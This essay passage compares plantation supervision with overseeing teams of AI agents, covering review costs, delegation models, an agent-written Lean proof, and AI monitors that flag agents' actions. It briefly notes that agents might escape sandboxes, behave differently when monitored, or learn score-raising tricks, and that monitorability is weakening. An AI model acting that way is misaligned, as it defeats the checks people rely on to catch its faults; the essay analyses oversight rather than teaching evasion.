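| Kind of check | Minutes per task | Agents per person | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
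| Judging a short answer with the improved display | 3.7 | 9.1 | 16 |
| Judging a short answer with the specification summary | 8.7 | 4.4 | 7 |
| A 5-minute handover and a 15-minute check | 20 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Reading the agents' whole log | 30 | 2 | 2 |

A different running time would change the third column but not the fourth. Real jobs could fall well outside the table's range, since reviewing an experiment like GPT-6 Astra's might take most of a day.

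None of these tests establishes a general supervision ratio. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not vary the number of agents, and Epoch's models worked without supervision. To find a ratio, researchers would have to assign similar people different numbers of agents, such as one, three, six and twelve, on the same jobs, then count both the jobs they finished and the faults they approved. Even then, the result might hold only for those jobs, just as the number of hands an overseer could manage depended on the crop and the drivers. A vendor who advertises that one employee can run twenty agents has left out the two most important figures, the minutes the employee spends on each result and the share of bad results the employee catches.

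The second figure makes a large difference at the top of the table. Suppose one in five results is wrong, and the person catches 13 of every 24 wrong ones, as people did in the controlled study. Someone running nine agents and judging 16 results an hour would approve about twelve wrong ones in an eight-hour day. With half as many agents and the same care over each result, they would approve about six, because they would have half as many results to judge. Only a better check would lower the share of wrong results that get through, and in the second user study people recognised the most errors with the summary that took them the longest.

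## Following an agent's steps or checking its results

A person supervising AI agents can check an agent's steps or its result for faults. Planters had much the same choice between driving a hoe gang and inspecting a marked square of ground once the work was done, and which cost less depended on the crop.

Following the steps is most useful when a result can look right and still be bad, like the figure that an agent based on a single fruit fly. It also lets a person stop an agent before it does something irreversible, such as placing forty overpriced orders. But it takes a long time, and people do it less well than one might expect, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' flowchart test showed.

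Checking an agent's result is usually quicker than following its steps. It can wait until the person is free, and it lets the agent choose its own method, which may be better than the one its supervisor had in mind. But it requires a standard to check against, which a scientist with new data may not have. And by the time someone rejects a result, the whole run has been wasted and any harm it caused has already happened.

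### Twenty agents and two faults

In an invented example of this choice, twenty agents each finish a task, and two of the results are faulty. A person who follows every agent's steps spends 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total, and misses 0.2 faults on average. Checking only the results takes 3 minutes each, or one hour in total, but the person misses 1 fault on average.

Following the steps therefore takes 5 hours and checking the results takes 1. If a missed fault costs *L* hours to put right, the totals are:

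following the steps = 5 + 0.2L

checking the results = 1 + L

These are equal when *L* is 5. Checking the results is cheaper while a missed fault costs less than 5 hours, and following the steps is cheaper above that. The same answer comes from figures for a single task:

break-even cost of a missed fault = extra minutes per task ÷ (share of results that are faulty × extra share of faults missed)

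Here the break-even point is 12 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4), or 300 minutes. If the agents improve until only one result in twenty is faulty, it doubles to 600 minutes. The case for checking results therefore gets stronger as agents improve, even if people get no better at checking. If checking results misses no more faults than following the steps, there is no break-even point, because checking results is quicker and remains the better choice however much harm a fault does.

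Checking results is also better when time is short. In one hour a person can check all twenty agents' results and find one fault on average, or follow only four agents' steps and find an average of 0.36. Checking results is therefore the better use of a single hour, however serious a missed fault would be, unless some of the tasks are known to be riskier than others.

### Who bears the cost of a missed fault

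The example treats the person who checks and the organisation that suffers from a missed fault as one. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, separate them. In their model, a worker chooses the probability of handing a task to an AI system, *d*, and the effort to put into checking what comes back, *s*. Both run from 0 to 1. The worker's expected cost is:

cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

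C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, so the first term covers the work the person keeps. The square brackets cover the work they hand over. C_a is the cost of running the AI system, which is often close to zero. C_v(s) is the cost of checking, which rises more and more steeply with effort because a checker finds the obvious errors first and then has to recompute figures or consult an expert.

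The last term is the cost of rework. The AI system succeeds with probability p_a, so it fails with probability 1 − p_a. The worker notices a failure with probability φ(s) and, if so, redoes the whole task at cost C_w. One version of φ is 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the worker is at spotting errors. If α is 3, the worker catches 78 per cent of errors at half the maximum effort and 95 per cent at full effort.

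This sum leaves out errors that the worker misses. They count separately, by lowering the chance that the task ends well:

chance of success = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w]

Here p_w is the worker's own success rate. The worker and the employer each gain from success and lose from failure, but usually by different amounts.

Costs and benefits both change in proportion to *d*, so the worker's best choice is almost always to hand over everything or nothing. The three options are therefore to do the task by hand, hand it over unchecked, or hand it over and check it. A small change in the AI system or in the worker's skill can make the worker switch from one option to another.

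Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that succeeds 65 per cent of the time and a worker who succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The employer also loses 0.3 units for each unit of effort the worker spends. Suppose the worker is so poor at spotting errors that checking isn't worth the effort, and doing the task by hand takes 2 units of effort. Handing it to the AI saves the worker 2 units and loses 1.4 through extra failures, a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 through those failures and gets back 0.6 in saved effort, a net loss of 2.

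A better AI system can make this worse. A worker for whom the task costs 1 unit would at first do it by hand, because handing it over would lose the worker 1.4 units. If the system's success rate rises to 70 per cent, that loss falls to 0.7 and this worker hands the task over too, which leaves the employer 1 unit worse off than before the improvement.

An overseer paid a share of the crop was in a similar position when he drove people too hard, because most of the damage fell on the workers and the owner. In the twenty-agent example, an employee who bears only a quarter of the loss from a missed fault has no reason to follow the agents' steps unless the fault would lose the organisation at least 20 hours. Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding people for checking, where an employer can observe it. But an employer can usually observe time spent more easily than attention, so such a reward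 could lead to a lot of scrolling without careful reading.

They also fit the formulas to the records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI help. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 per cent of cases, the AI system alone in 37 per cent, and the clinician with the system's output in 39.5 per cent. Using the system's output cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The formulas imply that checking took 91 per cent of the remaining time and caught only about 9 per cent of the system's errors.

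Those percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of how many errors the clinician caught depends on a single patient. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect the model to data, not as a test of the model.

### How much to review with a fixed budget

A person with twenty agents also has to divide a limited amount of attention among them. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, treats this as a budget. Reviewing a task costs 1, leaving it alone costs 0, and *B* is the average that the reviewer can afford, so a budget of 0.4 pays for reviewing two tasks in five. Let ε₀ be the error rate of unreviewed tasks and ε₁ the lower rate of reviewed ones. The capacity of the whole arrangement is then:

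C(B) = (1 − B)[1 − H(ε₀)] + B[1 − H(ε₁)]

*H* is binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 when it is a coin toss. The term in each pair of square brackets therefore measures how reliable a result is, and the formula averages this over reviewed and unreviewed tasks. Capacity rises linearly with *B*, so the best policy is to use the whole budget. Azevedo proves this for reviewers who pick tasks at random at a fixed rate. A reviewer who adapts to what earlier reviews found might do better.

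He also gives a more practical formula for the share of tasks that someone must review to reach a target:

share to review = (target success rate − success rate without review) ÷ (error rate without review × share of errors caught)

A reviewer who catches 65 per cent of errors would have to check about 85 per cent of the output to raise the agents' success rate from 55 to 80 per cent.

The agents in the invented example succeed 90 per cent of the time. Checking results catches half the faults, so a person has to check all twenty agents and correct every fault found to reach 95 per cent. Checking results can't reach 97 per cent, because even checking every agent misses half the faults. Following the steps catches nine faults in ten, so a person can reach 97 per cent by following 16 of the 20 agents, which takes 4 hours. A strict enough target can therefore rule out checking results even when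 it is the quicker method.

Azevedo derives a weight for deciding where to concentrate supervised work. It is proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), where σ is the agent's success rate at a kind of task. The weight is highest at a success rate of 75 per cent. At 99 per cent it is less than a third as high, because a reviewer would rarely find an error. It also falls at very low success rates, where a reviewer ends up redoing most of the work. The weight does not account for how serious an error is. An agent that pays invoices correctly 99 times in 100 may need closer review than one that drafts acceptable memos three times in four.

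Azevedo is more persuasive about a problem he calls masking. An agent that is right two-thirds of the time looks 90 per cent reliable if a reviewer catches and corrects 70 per cent of its errors. A manager who sees only the corrected work may decide that the agent no longer needs review, and accuracy then falls back to two-thirds. On the Georgia rice plantation, where the driver made people redo bad work, an owner who saw only the finished squares could have made the same mistake. Azevedo recommends recording how often the work is right before review as well as after it.

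His tests are mostly simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory, including that a reviewer always catches the same share of errors. Human reviewers are less consistent because their attention slackens after a long run of good results.

### How many agents to run

In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), the designer of a system chooses both the number of agents and how strongly to reward them. The designer cannot see each agent's effort, only the team's total output with some random error. The variance of that error is G(n)σ², where *n* is the number of agents and σ² is the basic noise in the measurement. *G* grows faster than *n*, so doubling the team more than doubles this variance.

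Each agent receives a share *b* of measured output. Let *q* be the value of a unit of output, *c* the cost of an agent's effort and *r* the strength of its aversion to uncertain rewards. For a team of fixed size, the best reward is:

b = q ÷ (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

The reward should therefore be weaker when measurement is noisier, because it then depends more on luck. But if the designer can also choose the team size, and G(*n*) is a power of *n*, the best reward does not depend on noise. When G(*n*) = A*n*², for example, the best reward is q/2 and the best team size is 1 ÷ √(Arcσ²).

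If *Arc* is 0.0025 and the noise variance σ² is 1 (both values are invented), the best team has 20 agents and the reward is half of *q*. If σ² rises to 4, the designer should cut the team to 10 agents and keep the reward the same. Keeping all 20 agents would require cutting the reward to a fifth of *q*, and would earn 20 per cent less than the team of 10.

Ray then adds an AI supervisor that can reduce the noise at a cost. With the same *G*, halving the cost of its monitoring doubles the best team size. But the supervisor must also be rewarded, so it is worth using only if it lets the designer run more than twice as many agents. For a team of fixed size, it is most valuable when measurement is moderately noisy, because a mechanical measure is good enough when there is little noise and the supervisor becomes too expensive to motivate when there is too much.

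Rewards are the least realistic part of the model, because the agents people run today do not keep a share of what they produce. Ray explains the agents' aversion to risk by suggesting that a low payoff might use up an agent's budget and shut it down. He advises running fewer agents when results are hard to measure, but in his model noise does harm only by making rewards uncertain. If agents are not paid, his advice needs another justification. A person's limited attention is one, since unclear results take longer to judge and the person can therefore handle fewer agents.

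### A proof that a computer could check

By this reasoning, one person should be able to run a very large team where checking the result is easy and exact. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2). Dozens of agents running a Claude model wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed them with occasional notes on priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem "to be done soon".

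The proof has 13 million lines. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it. The original proof was 129 pages long, and human reviewers still found it hard to check. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, and two months later one of the several mathematicians verifying it asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair the gap.

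With Lean, people have much less to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the people on the project wrote no mathematics and only one line of code, the statement of the theorem. If that line had been wrong, the agents could have spent 11 days proving something else, so a program compared it with the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The proof also had to rest on accepted axioms, and a second independent program rechecked it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to write the same proof in Lean, compiled the code himself.

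These extra checks were sensible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem in only a few lines. So the check is exact only as long as the checking software works. Even so, following the agents' steps would have given people almost no extra confidence that the theorem had been proved.

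Rice planters could measure work easily partly because ditches already divided their fields. Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with colleagues at Columbia University, divided the agents' work in a similar way. Their research group, DAPLab (2026), explains that the platform links mathematical statements in a tree so that agents can work on different parts in parallel. Each unit of work, called a card, contained one statement, along with its proof once the platform had accepted one. Early attempts without the platform had failed because the agents lost track of what was done.

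Cards of the same form could take very different amounts of work, as squares of the same size did on the rice coast. One agent estimated that a card would take days, but another saw that the proof idea depended on a theorem the project had rated at months of work. Agents also checked whether one another's statements were true before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could have wasted days looking for one.

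Anthropic later repeated the proof with a newer model. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The team had an easier job because it started with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results from the first proof. No person could have followed a thousand agents for a day, but people could know that the proof was right without doing so.

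### A discovery that takes longer to judge than to make

Suppose, by contrast, that 1,000 agents search DNA databases for 20 hours and report a new enzyme system. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists may already have found it without publishing.

A computer can quickly confirm that a DNA sequence is in a database, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work, and no database lists other scientists' unpublished findings. In this respect, the search is more like growing tobacco than growing rice, because the easy check leaves out what matters most.

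Following the steps would also take a long time. A person who spent one minute reading about each of the agents' 20,000 combined hours of work would need more than eight working weeks. A full record could show what instructions people gave and which databases the agents searched, which would help settle how much of the discovery was the agents' own, but it could not show everything that had influenced the model during training. For work like this, which depends more on judgement than on volume, a supervisor may need to read selected steps, test the result and ask outside experts, and may still be unsure.

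Christian Catalini and his co-authors argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheaper to do, the ability to check it becomes the scarce input. The invented enzyme search fits this well, because the agents produce a claim in a day that specialists could need much longer to judge. The Fermat proof fits less well, because software did nearly all the checking. But checking a proof that long was also slow expert work until mathematicians spent years building Lean and Mathlib. How scarce checking becomes will depend partly on how many other kinds of work people can put into a form a machine can test.

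### AI monitors between the person and the agents

Where no such test exists, a person can hand some of the watching to an AI monitor, a model that reads what other agents do and flags problems. The monitor takes over most of the reading that makes following the steps so much work. Monitors commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Some can block an action before it does harm. A monitor's warning can also trigger automatic safeguards or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

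The thousand agents that repeated the Fermat proof worked under two such layers. Martin describes a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Each agent also worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no internet access. Lean could not replace these precautions because it checks only the proof, and an agent that tried to break out of its sandbox could still submit a correct one.

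Adding a monitor changes the figures for the twenty agents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person checks all the results and a monitor then picks out five tasks for closer attention. Those tasks contain 80% of the faults that the check missed. The person spends 75 minutes following the steps of the five tasks and recognises 90% of the faults in them.

| Method | Hours of attention | Faults missed | Total if a fault costs 1 hour | 5 hours | 40 hours |
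|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following all the steps | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 13 |
| Checking the results only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 41 |
| Checking the results, then following the flagged tasks | 2.25 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The combination takes the least time overall when a missed fault would waste between about 1.7 and 34 hours. If a fault would waste less, the extra 75 minutes are not worth spending, and if it would waste more, the person should still follow everything. The monitor is useful because it shows the person where to look. Following five tasks picked at random would take just as long, and they would contain the missing fault only about a quarter of the time.

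False alarms can use up the time that a monitor saves. If each of a thousand agents takes 100 actions an hour and the monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, it raises 100 false alarms an hour. Clearing them would take five hours at three minutes each. A supervisor can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real faults.

Someone also has to check the monitor. Henry Laurens faced a similar problem when he had to trust the enslaved manager who reported on his overseers. Azevedo cites research showing that AI models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may therefore miss the errors they tend to make. Planting a few known faults among the tasks would show how many the monitor catches, though only for the kinds of fault that people think to plant.

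The catch rate may also fall as agents improve. Taylor and colleagues used AISI's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make it possible to monitor agents. They found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. If the monitor in the example caught the missing fault only half the time, the combined method would take the least time overall only when a fault wasted between about 2.8 and 7.9 hours. If a fault wasted more time than that, the person would have to go back to following all twenty agents, using records that might also have become less revealing.

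## Where the plantation comparison misleads

Planters tried to control enslaved people, who had every reason to resist. AI agents usually go wrong for other reasons, so their supervisors have to look for different problems. Some differences make agents less work to oversee than enslaved workers were, and others make them more.

### Resistance and error

Olmsted wrote that enslaved people seldom refused an order, but that if they disliked a job, they pretended to do it and made sure it failed. He called this "sogering", a slang form of "soldiering", which meant shirking while appearing to work. The management scholar Bill Cooke quotes this passage in *The Denial of Slavery in Management Studies* (2002) and points out that Frederick Taylor set out to stop "soldiering" in factories fifty years later.

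An AI agent can also follow an instruction and defeat its purpose, for example by closing customers' complaints without resolving them. This may look like what a field worker did, but the worker knew what the owner wanted and chose not to provide it, while the agent has usually misread the instruction, lacked some information or learned the wrong behaviour in training. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the economists' terms "principal" and "agent" but drop the assumption that the agent has interests of its own. They refer instead to misalignment and drift, meaning that a model's dispositions diverge from what the principal set out.

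Error is easier to monitor than resistance in one respect. Olmsted saw enslaved people stop working whenever the overseer reached the far end of the line, so the overseer learned little about the rest of the day from the minutes he watched. A misread instruction produces the same fault whether or not anyone is looking, and a supervisor can inspect the work at any time. This advantage disappears if a model has learned to behave differently when it detects a monitor, and newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

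Correcting an error can take more work, though, because the supervisor has to find out what was unclear. A threat may make someone who is holding back work harder, but it can't give an agent information it never had. With an employee, one conversation is often enough. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and that employees absorb much of what an employer cares about from training and colleagues. An agent may answer the same question well without changing how it works.

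Baum and colleagues want the principal to write down the rules, priorities and limits before the agent starts, along with the conditions under which it must stop and ask. This takes time, but every copy of the agent can use the same instructions. If writing them takes five hours and saves three minutes of checking per task, the time saved equals the time spent after 100 tasks, or five tasks for each of twenty agents. A planter's written rules worked only if someone told him when the overseer broke them. Software can enforce some of an agent's limits, such as a cap on spending, but not a rule about being considerate to students.

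The most important difference is moral, and a calculation of monitoring costs leaves it out. When the girl on the Mississippi estate slipped out of her gang, her absence counted in the planter's sum as a loss from an unnoticed fault. She had briefly escaped people who had no right to her labour, and the overseer flogged her for it. Cooke cites the historian Kenneth Stampp's view that enslaved people had a moral code that made resistance a duty. Calling their resistance a fault means taking the owner's side, but there is no similar objection to calling it a fault when an AI agent overpays a supplier.

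### Tiredness and free time

Someone overseeing AI agents can rule out exhaustion as a cause of poor work, which a plantation overseer looking at a low picking weight could not. An agent's work may still get worse late in a long job, when it has a lot of text to keep track of, but starting a fresh copy often helps. Faults are therefore a little easier to diagnose in agents.

The task system's main reward, free time, has no clear counterpart for AI agents. A rice worker who hoed a square badly had to redo it and lost part of the afternoon, so workers had a reason to do the job properly the first time, and the driver had less to correct. An agent loses no free time when its work is sent back. If one result in five is faulty, and the user catches every fault and sends the work back, each acceptable result takes 1.25 attempts on average. At 20 minutes per check, the user spends 25 minutes checking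 for each acceptable result instead of 20. The user bears the whole burden of faulty work, much of which fell on the worker under the task system.

Developers do use rewards in training, where a high score strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. But this happens before the user gets the agent, and the behaviour may include tricks that raise the score without doing the job. Users have less reason to worry about the ratchet effect, since an agent gets no free time from finishing early and so has none to protect by working slowly to avoid a larger task.

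### Twenty copies of one model

Some planters tried to judge many workers from a few. Cooke quotes an eighteenth-century diarist who divided each gang into good, middling and indifferent hands. He wanted someone to watch one person in each class for a day, and then held the rest of the class to that person's pace. When he tested a foreman, he took a fifth off the day's output before using it as the standard, presumably because nobody could keep up that pace. But two people in the same class could still differ in strength, in health and in how much they chose to reveal.

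Copies of one AI model resemble each other far more closely than the workers on a plantation did, because they share everything the model learned in training. Suppose twenty copies each do a similar job, and each result has a one-in-ten chance of being faulty. If the faults are unrelated, a person who checks five results has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, and the other fifteen contain an average of 1.5 faulty results.

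Suppose instead that the copies share a fault, so that all twenty results are wrong in one batch out of ten and all are right in the other nine. The average is still two wrong results per batch, but a person can judge a whole batch by checking one result, provided they recognise the fault. At three minutes per check, that takes three minutes instead of an hour.

Skipping the check is also riskier with AI agents. If each fault takes five hours to fix, a bad batch with 20 faults takes 100 hours. On a rice plantation, one careless worker spoiled one square, and it usually took something like a bad order from the overseer to spoil the whole field.

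Most teams of agents fall between these two cases, because copies get different files and instructions, and chance affects what a model writes. The person in charge rarely knows beforehand which faults the copies share. Asking another copy to check the work may not help, since it is likely to misread a web page in the same way the first copy did.

### Logs without reasons and work without weights

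When tools disappeared during the rice harvest of 1817, James Hales could not tell whom to blame. An AI agent's log normally lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent, so someone who notices a fault can trace it to a particular step. Unlike an overseer's inquiries, this involves no flogging, and it takes far less work.

But a log may not show why the agent acted. The model may explain each step in writing, but someone must check the explanation too, and it may leave out what determined the choice. Each step can also look sensible while the whole job goes wrong. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but still fails to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

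Jefferson measured work unusually well in the nail factory on his Virginia estate. Every morning except Sunday he weighed out iron rod to each enslaved worker. At dusk he weighed the nails and calculated how much iron the most and least efficient workers had wasted. He therefore knew both output and waste, which was more than a cotton planter could learn from weighing cotton. Cooke treats this practice as an early form of Taylor's scientific management.

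Much of what agents do has no such measure. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that sorts a research leader's mail, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down requests, handling dozens of items an hour. At forty an hour, it would handle 320 in an eight-hour day, and the leader would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to review them at 30 seconds each. Checking a monthly count of messages answered would take her almost no time, but she would not learn from it that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished work, or had put off the same student three times for reasons that each seemed fair.

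To check such work, she first has to decide what counts as good, and a colleague might decide differently. Without an agreed measure, checking is slower and its result less certain.

### Costs that planters left out

Supervision looked cheap on plantations partly because owners did not pay for all of it. According to Econlib, an online economics library, most able-bodied white men in the South had to serve on slave patrols. Those who were exempt usually had to pay a fine or hire a substitute, so farmers who owned nobody helped guard the people whom planters enslaved. The economist Jeffrey Hummel used the fines to estimate that patrol duty cost at least $4.5 million a year. That is a little over $1 for each of the four million enslaved people, or roughly a fifth of what Isaac Ball paid his overseer per enslaved person.

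Fugitive Slave Laws required the return of people who escaped to the free states. Without these laws and slave patrols, a planter would have needed more guards or better rewards to keep the same people at work. The threat of a whipping or a sale also saved him money, since it cost almost nothing to make and still worked when the driver was out of sight.

Enslaved people bore most of the cost themselves. According to *One Giant Leap*, an enslaved person's labour cost a slaveholder about $60 a year. Half of that was food and other upkeep, and half was the yearly equivalent of the person's price. *One Giant Leap* compares this with three rough estimates of what slavery cost the person who did the work:

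| Basis of the estimate | Yearly cost to an enslaved person | Excess over the slaveholder's $60 | Excess for 4 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay needed for gang labour after emancipation | $100 | $40 | $160 million |
| The same, plus the value of non-working hours | $180 | $120 | $480 million |
| The value people place on their lives when they accept dangerous work | $420 | $360 | $1.44 billion |

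The first estimate takes the $40 a year that free farm labour earned per person, counting children, and multiplies it by 2.5 because gang contracts paid about that much more. The second adds another $80 for the rest of the person's time. The third values a life at 150 times yearly income, or $6,000, and takes 7 per cent of that as the yearly cost. Its total equals 35 per cent of United States output in 1860.

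The third estimate is the least certain, because economists devised the method to value small risks of death at work, not the loss of a person's freedom. But even by the first estimate, gang labour would have required $60 a year more in pay than ordinary farm work, about twelve times what Ball's overseer cost per enslaved person.

Fogel and Engerman's own figures also suggest a large loss. According to Econlib, they estimated that gang labour cost enslaved people $84 million in 1850 and caused the South a net loss of $74 million. Planters therefore gained about $10 million, or about one dollar for every eight the workers lost.

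Allen and colleagues estimate that ending slavery raised the welfare of enslaved people by roughly 1,200 per cent and lowered that of free workers by 0.7 per cent. In their model, total output rises by 9.1 per cent as freed people leave farming and move north, whereas in *One Giant Leap* it falls. Most freed people stayed in the South for decades, so the model's gain is probably a better guide to what the economy could eventually reach than to the years just after the war.

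A firm that uses AI agents can also overlook the burden it puts on other people, though that burden is far smaller. Suppose an agent saves its user three hours by emailing 500 people to confirm a detail, and each of them spends two minutes replying. The replies take nearly 17 hours in total, but a firm that counts only its own hours will conclude that the agent saved time. Unlike enslaved people given an order, the recipients were free to ignore the message.

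### Slavery as a management case

Some people object to treating slavery as a management problem at all. The Root's *'Enslave Africans' as a Lesson Plan Is Bad Business* reports on a London school exercise in which pupils aged 13 and 14 wrote business plans for capturing and enslaving Africans. The writer Althea Legal-Miller objected that teaching the subject this way "serves to erase violence". Dividing an overseer's salary by the number of people he supervised can do the same, because the resulting cost per hand leaves out the whipping.

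Rosenthal (2021) finds the same omission in the planters' own paperwork. Her article, *Reckoning with Slavery*, shares its title with the 1976 book. The version in Nonprofit Quarterly describes a printed form from Friendship, a sugar plantation in British Guiana, which a bookkeeper or overseer filled in for the absent owner in August 1828. He counted the enslaved people by occupation and again by age and sex, and checked that both totals came to 329. The owner could see at a glance that nobody was missing, but the form left out the people's lives and the violence they endured.

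Rosenthal writes that this work makes her uncomfortable, partly because the figures hide the brutality so easily. She sees that as a reason to teach the material as a warning about what managers overlook when they know people only as numbers. The New Inquiry's *didn’t want to be perceived as saying something positive about slavery* quotes her asking how much more careful managers need to be if they use techniques slaveholders also used.

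Cooke argues that leaving slavery out falsifies the history of management. Standard histories date modern management to the American railways of the 1840s. He finds that they exclude plantations on the grounds that slavery was not capitalist, that its methods were simple, and that it had no distinct group of managers. Alfred Chandler, whose history Cooke discusses most, gave slavery three pages out of 500 and called the plantation an ancient form of production.

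Cooke answers that planters invested for profit, wrote rules for every job and read farm journals with articles such as "On the Management of Slaves". They also argued about supervision ratios. In 1847 James Henry Hammond thought an ordinary white man could attend to at most 10 to 20 workers, except in corn and cotton. The census counted 37,883 overseers in 1860, twice as many as ten years earlier. The published version of Cooke's article rounds this to 38,000 managers for four million enslaved people, or about one for every 105. He calls the omission a denial because the evidence was already in well-known, prize-winning books.

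Some of Cooke's evidence is weaker than the rest. He takes his picture of closely linked gangs from Fogel, and Francis Terry Leak's diary has since cast doubt on it. Olmstead and Rhode write that comparisons of plantations with factories and modern management "obscure far more than they reveal". By one definition they cite, an assembly line needs interchangeable parts, single-purpose machines, and belts or slides that bring the work to the worker, none of which a cotton field had. But Cooke's argument doesn't depend on the assembly line, because the overseers, written rules and records of output are enough to show that many planters managed people systematically.

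Similarities between plantation management and later management do not show that later managers learned from planters. *How Not To Think About the Relationship Between African Slavery and Business* (2022), a blog post, argues that people who claim such an influence never specify how management today is measurably different because of slavery. It proposes comparing American counties by how many enslaved people lived there in 1860, as researchers have done for murder rates. That method could detect a local legacy, but not the influence of an idea that had spread to every county through books and business schools. The comparison with AI agents does not depend on such influence, because people can face similar supervision problems without having learned from each other.

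### Plantations and computing

Meredith Whittaker, in *Origin Stories*, does argue that the plantation influenced the computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in nineteenth-century England, also wrote a book on managing factories. He advised owners to split work into simple parts, record how fast people did them and pay less for the parts that took less skill. Whittaker argues that planters had developed such methods earlier, and notes that British capitalists read plantation manuals.

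Babbage modelled his first machine, the Difference Engine, on the way the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised people to produce huge mathematical tables. De Prony had a few mathematicians write instructions for 60 to 80 clerks, many of them former hairdressers, and Babbage designed the engine to do the clerks' work. He also insisted that his engines print their results as they went along. Whittaker sees this as a way to monitor the operator, though she accepts that it also helped to find errors, which would be a sufficient reason for printing the results.

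Whittaker shows close resemblances between plantation and factory methods, but has less evidence that Babbage himself drew on plantations. De Prony got his idea from Adam Smith, and Babbage wrote little about slavery beyond opposing it and citing testimony on its cruelty. Whittaker writes that Babbage reworked plantation methods "knowingly or not". She also warns that there is "no easy equivalence" between plantation slavery, which relied on terror, and industrial work.

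In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) writes about the people behind a product whom its users never see. He visited Oak Alley, a Louisiana sugar plantation where an enslaved gardener, recorded only as Antoine, found a way to graft pecan trees. A later owner entered the nuts in an exhibition in 1876 and won an award.

Sarkar thinks that talk of "collaborating" with AI hides workers in a similar way, because most AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. He cites an investigation that found Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for helping to train ChatGPT's filters against harmful text. One called the work torture. Sarkar prefers to call AI a tool, because nobody says a carpenter collaborates with a hammer. He adds that even the worst data labelling does not approach the coercion and suffering of colonial plantations.

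The labellers affect monitoring cost because they do some of the checking in advance. Marking a harmful answer during training saves users from catching similar answers later. The users' accounts leave out the labellers' low pay and distress. "Tool" is an awkward word for an agent that can work unattended for a day, but Sarkar's point about the hidden workers holds whatever people call the software.

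Calling an agent a tool also implies that nobody can wrong it, a claim now in dispute. In October 2026, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* that Anthropic had announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research, and Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December 2026, TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...* that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because telling models in training that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control. This risk is a reason to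 be careful about training, but it does not settle whether models can suffer. If they can, the user's calculation leaves out a harm to the agents. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, whereas enslaved people described their suffering in detail.

### Free piecework as a precedent

Free piecework allows a comparison that doesn't involve slavery. A pieceworker earns a set amount for each acceptable item, so the employer can check the results and mostly leave the method to the worker, much as under the task system. But a pieceworker can quit, so an employer who wants exhausting work has to pay enough to keep people, and more of the cost of that work appears in his accounts. Landowners gave up gang labour after emancipation for this reason.

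Piecework gives people a reason to hurry and let quality slip, so employers need inspectors. Workers can also hold back because they expect employers to respond to higher output by cutting the rate or raising the quota, which is known as the ratchet effect. The incentive in piecework depends on pay, so it does not carry over to an AI agent that earns nothing.

The incentive in task labour might carry over to the company that supplies the agent, if users paid only for results that passed a check. Suppose a run costs $2, a check takes $5 of the user's time, and four results in five are good. A user who pays for every run spends $7 per attempt, or $8.75 per good result. A supplier who charged only for good results would need $2.50 for each to cover the failures, and the user would still spend $8.75. If only half the results were good and the supplier's price stayed at $2.50, a good result would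 cost the user $14 when paying for every run and $12.50 when paying only for good results. The supplier would absorb the cost of the extra failed runs, but the user would still pay for every check, which is the larger expense.

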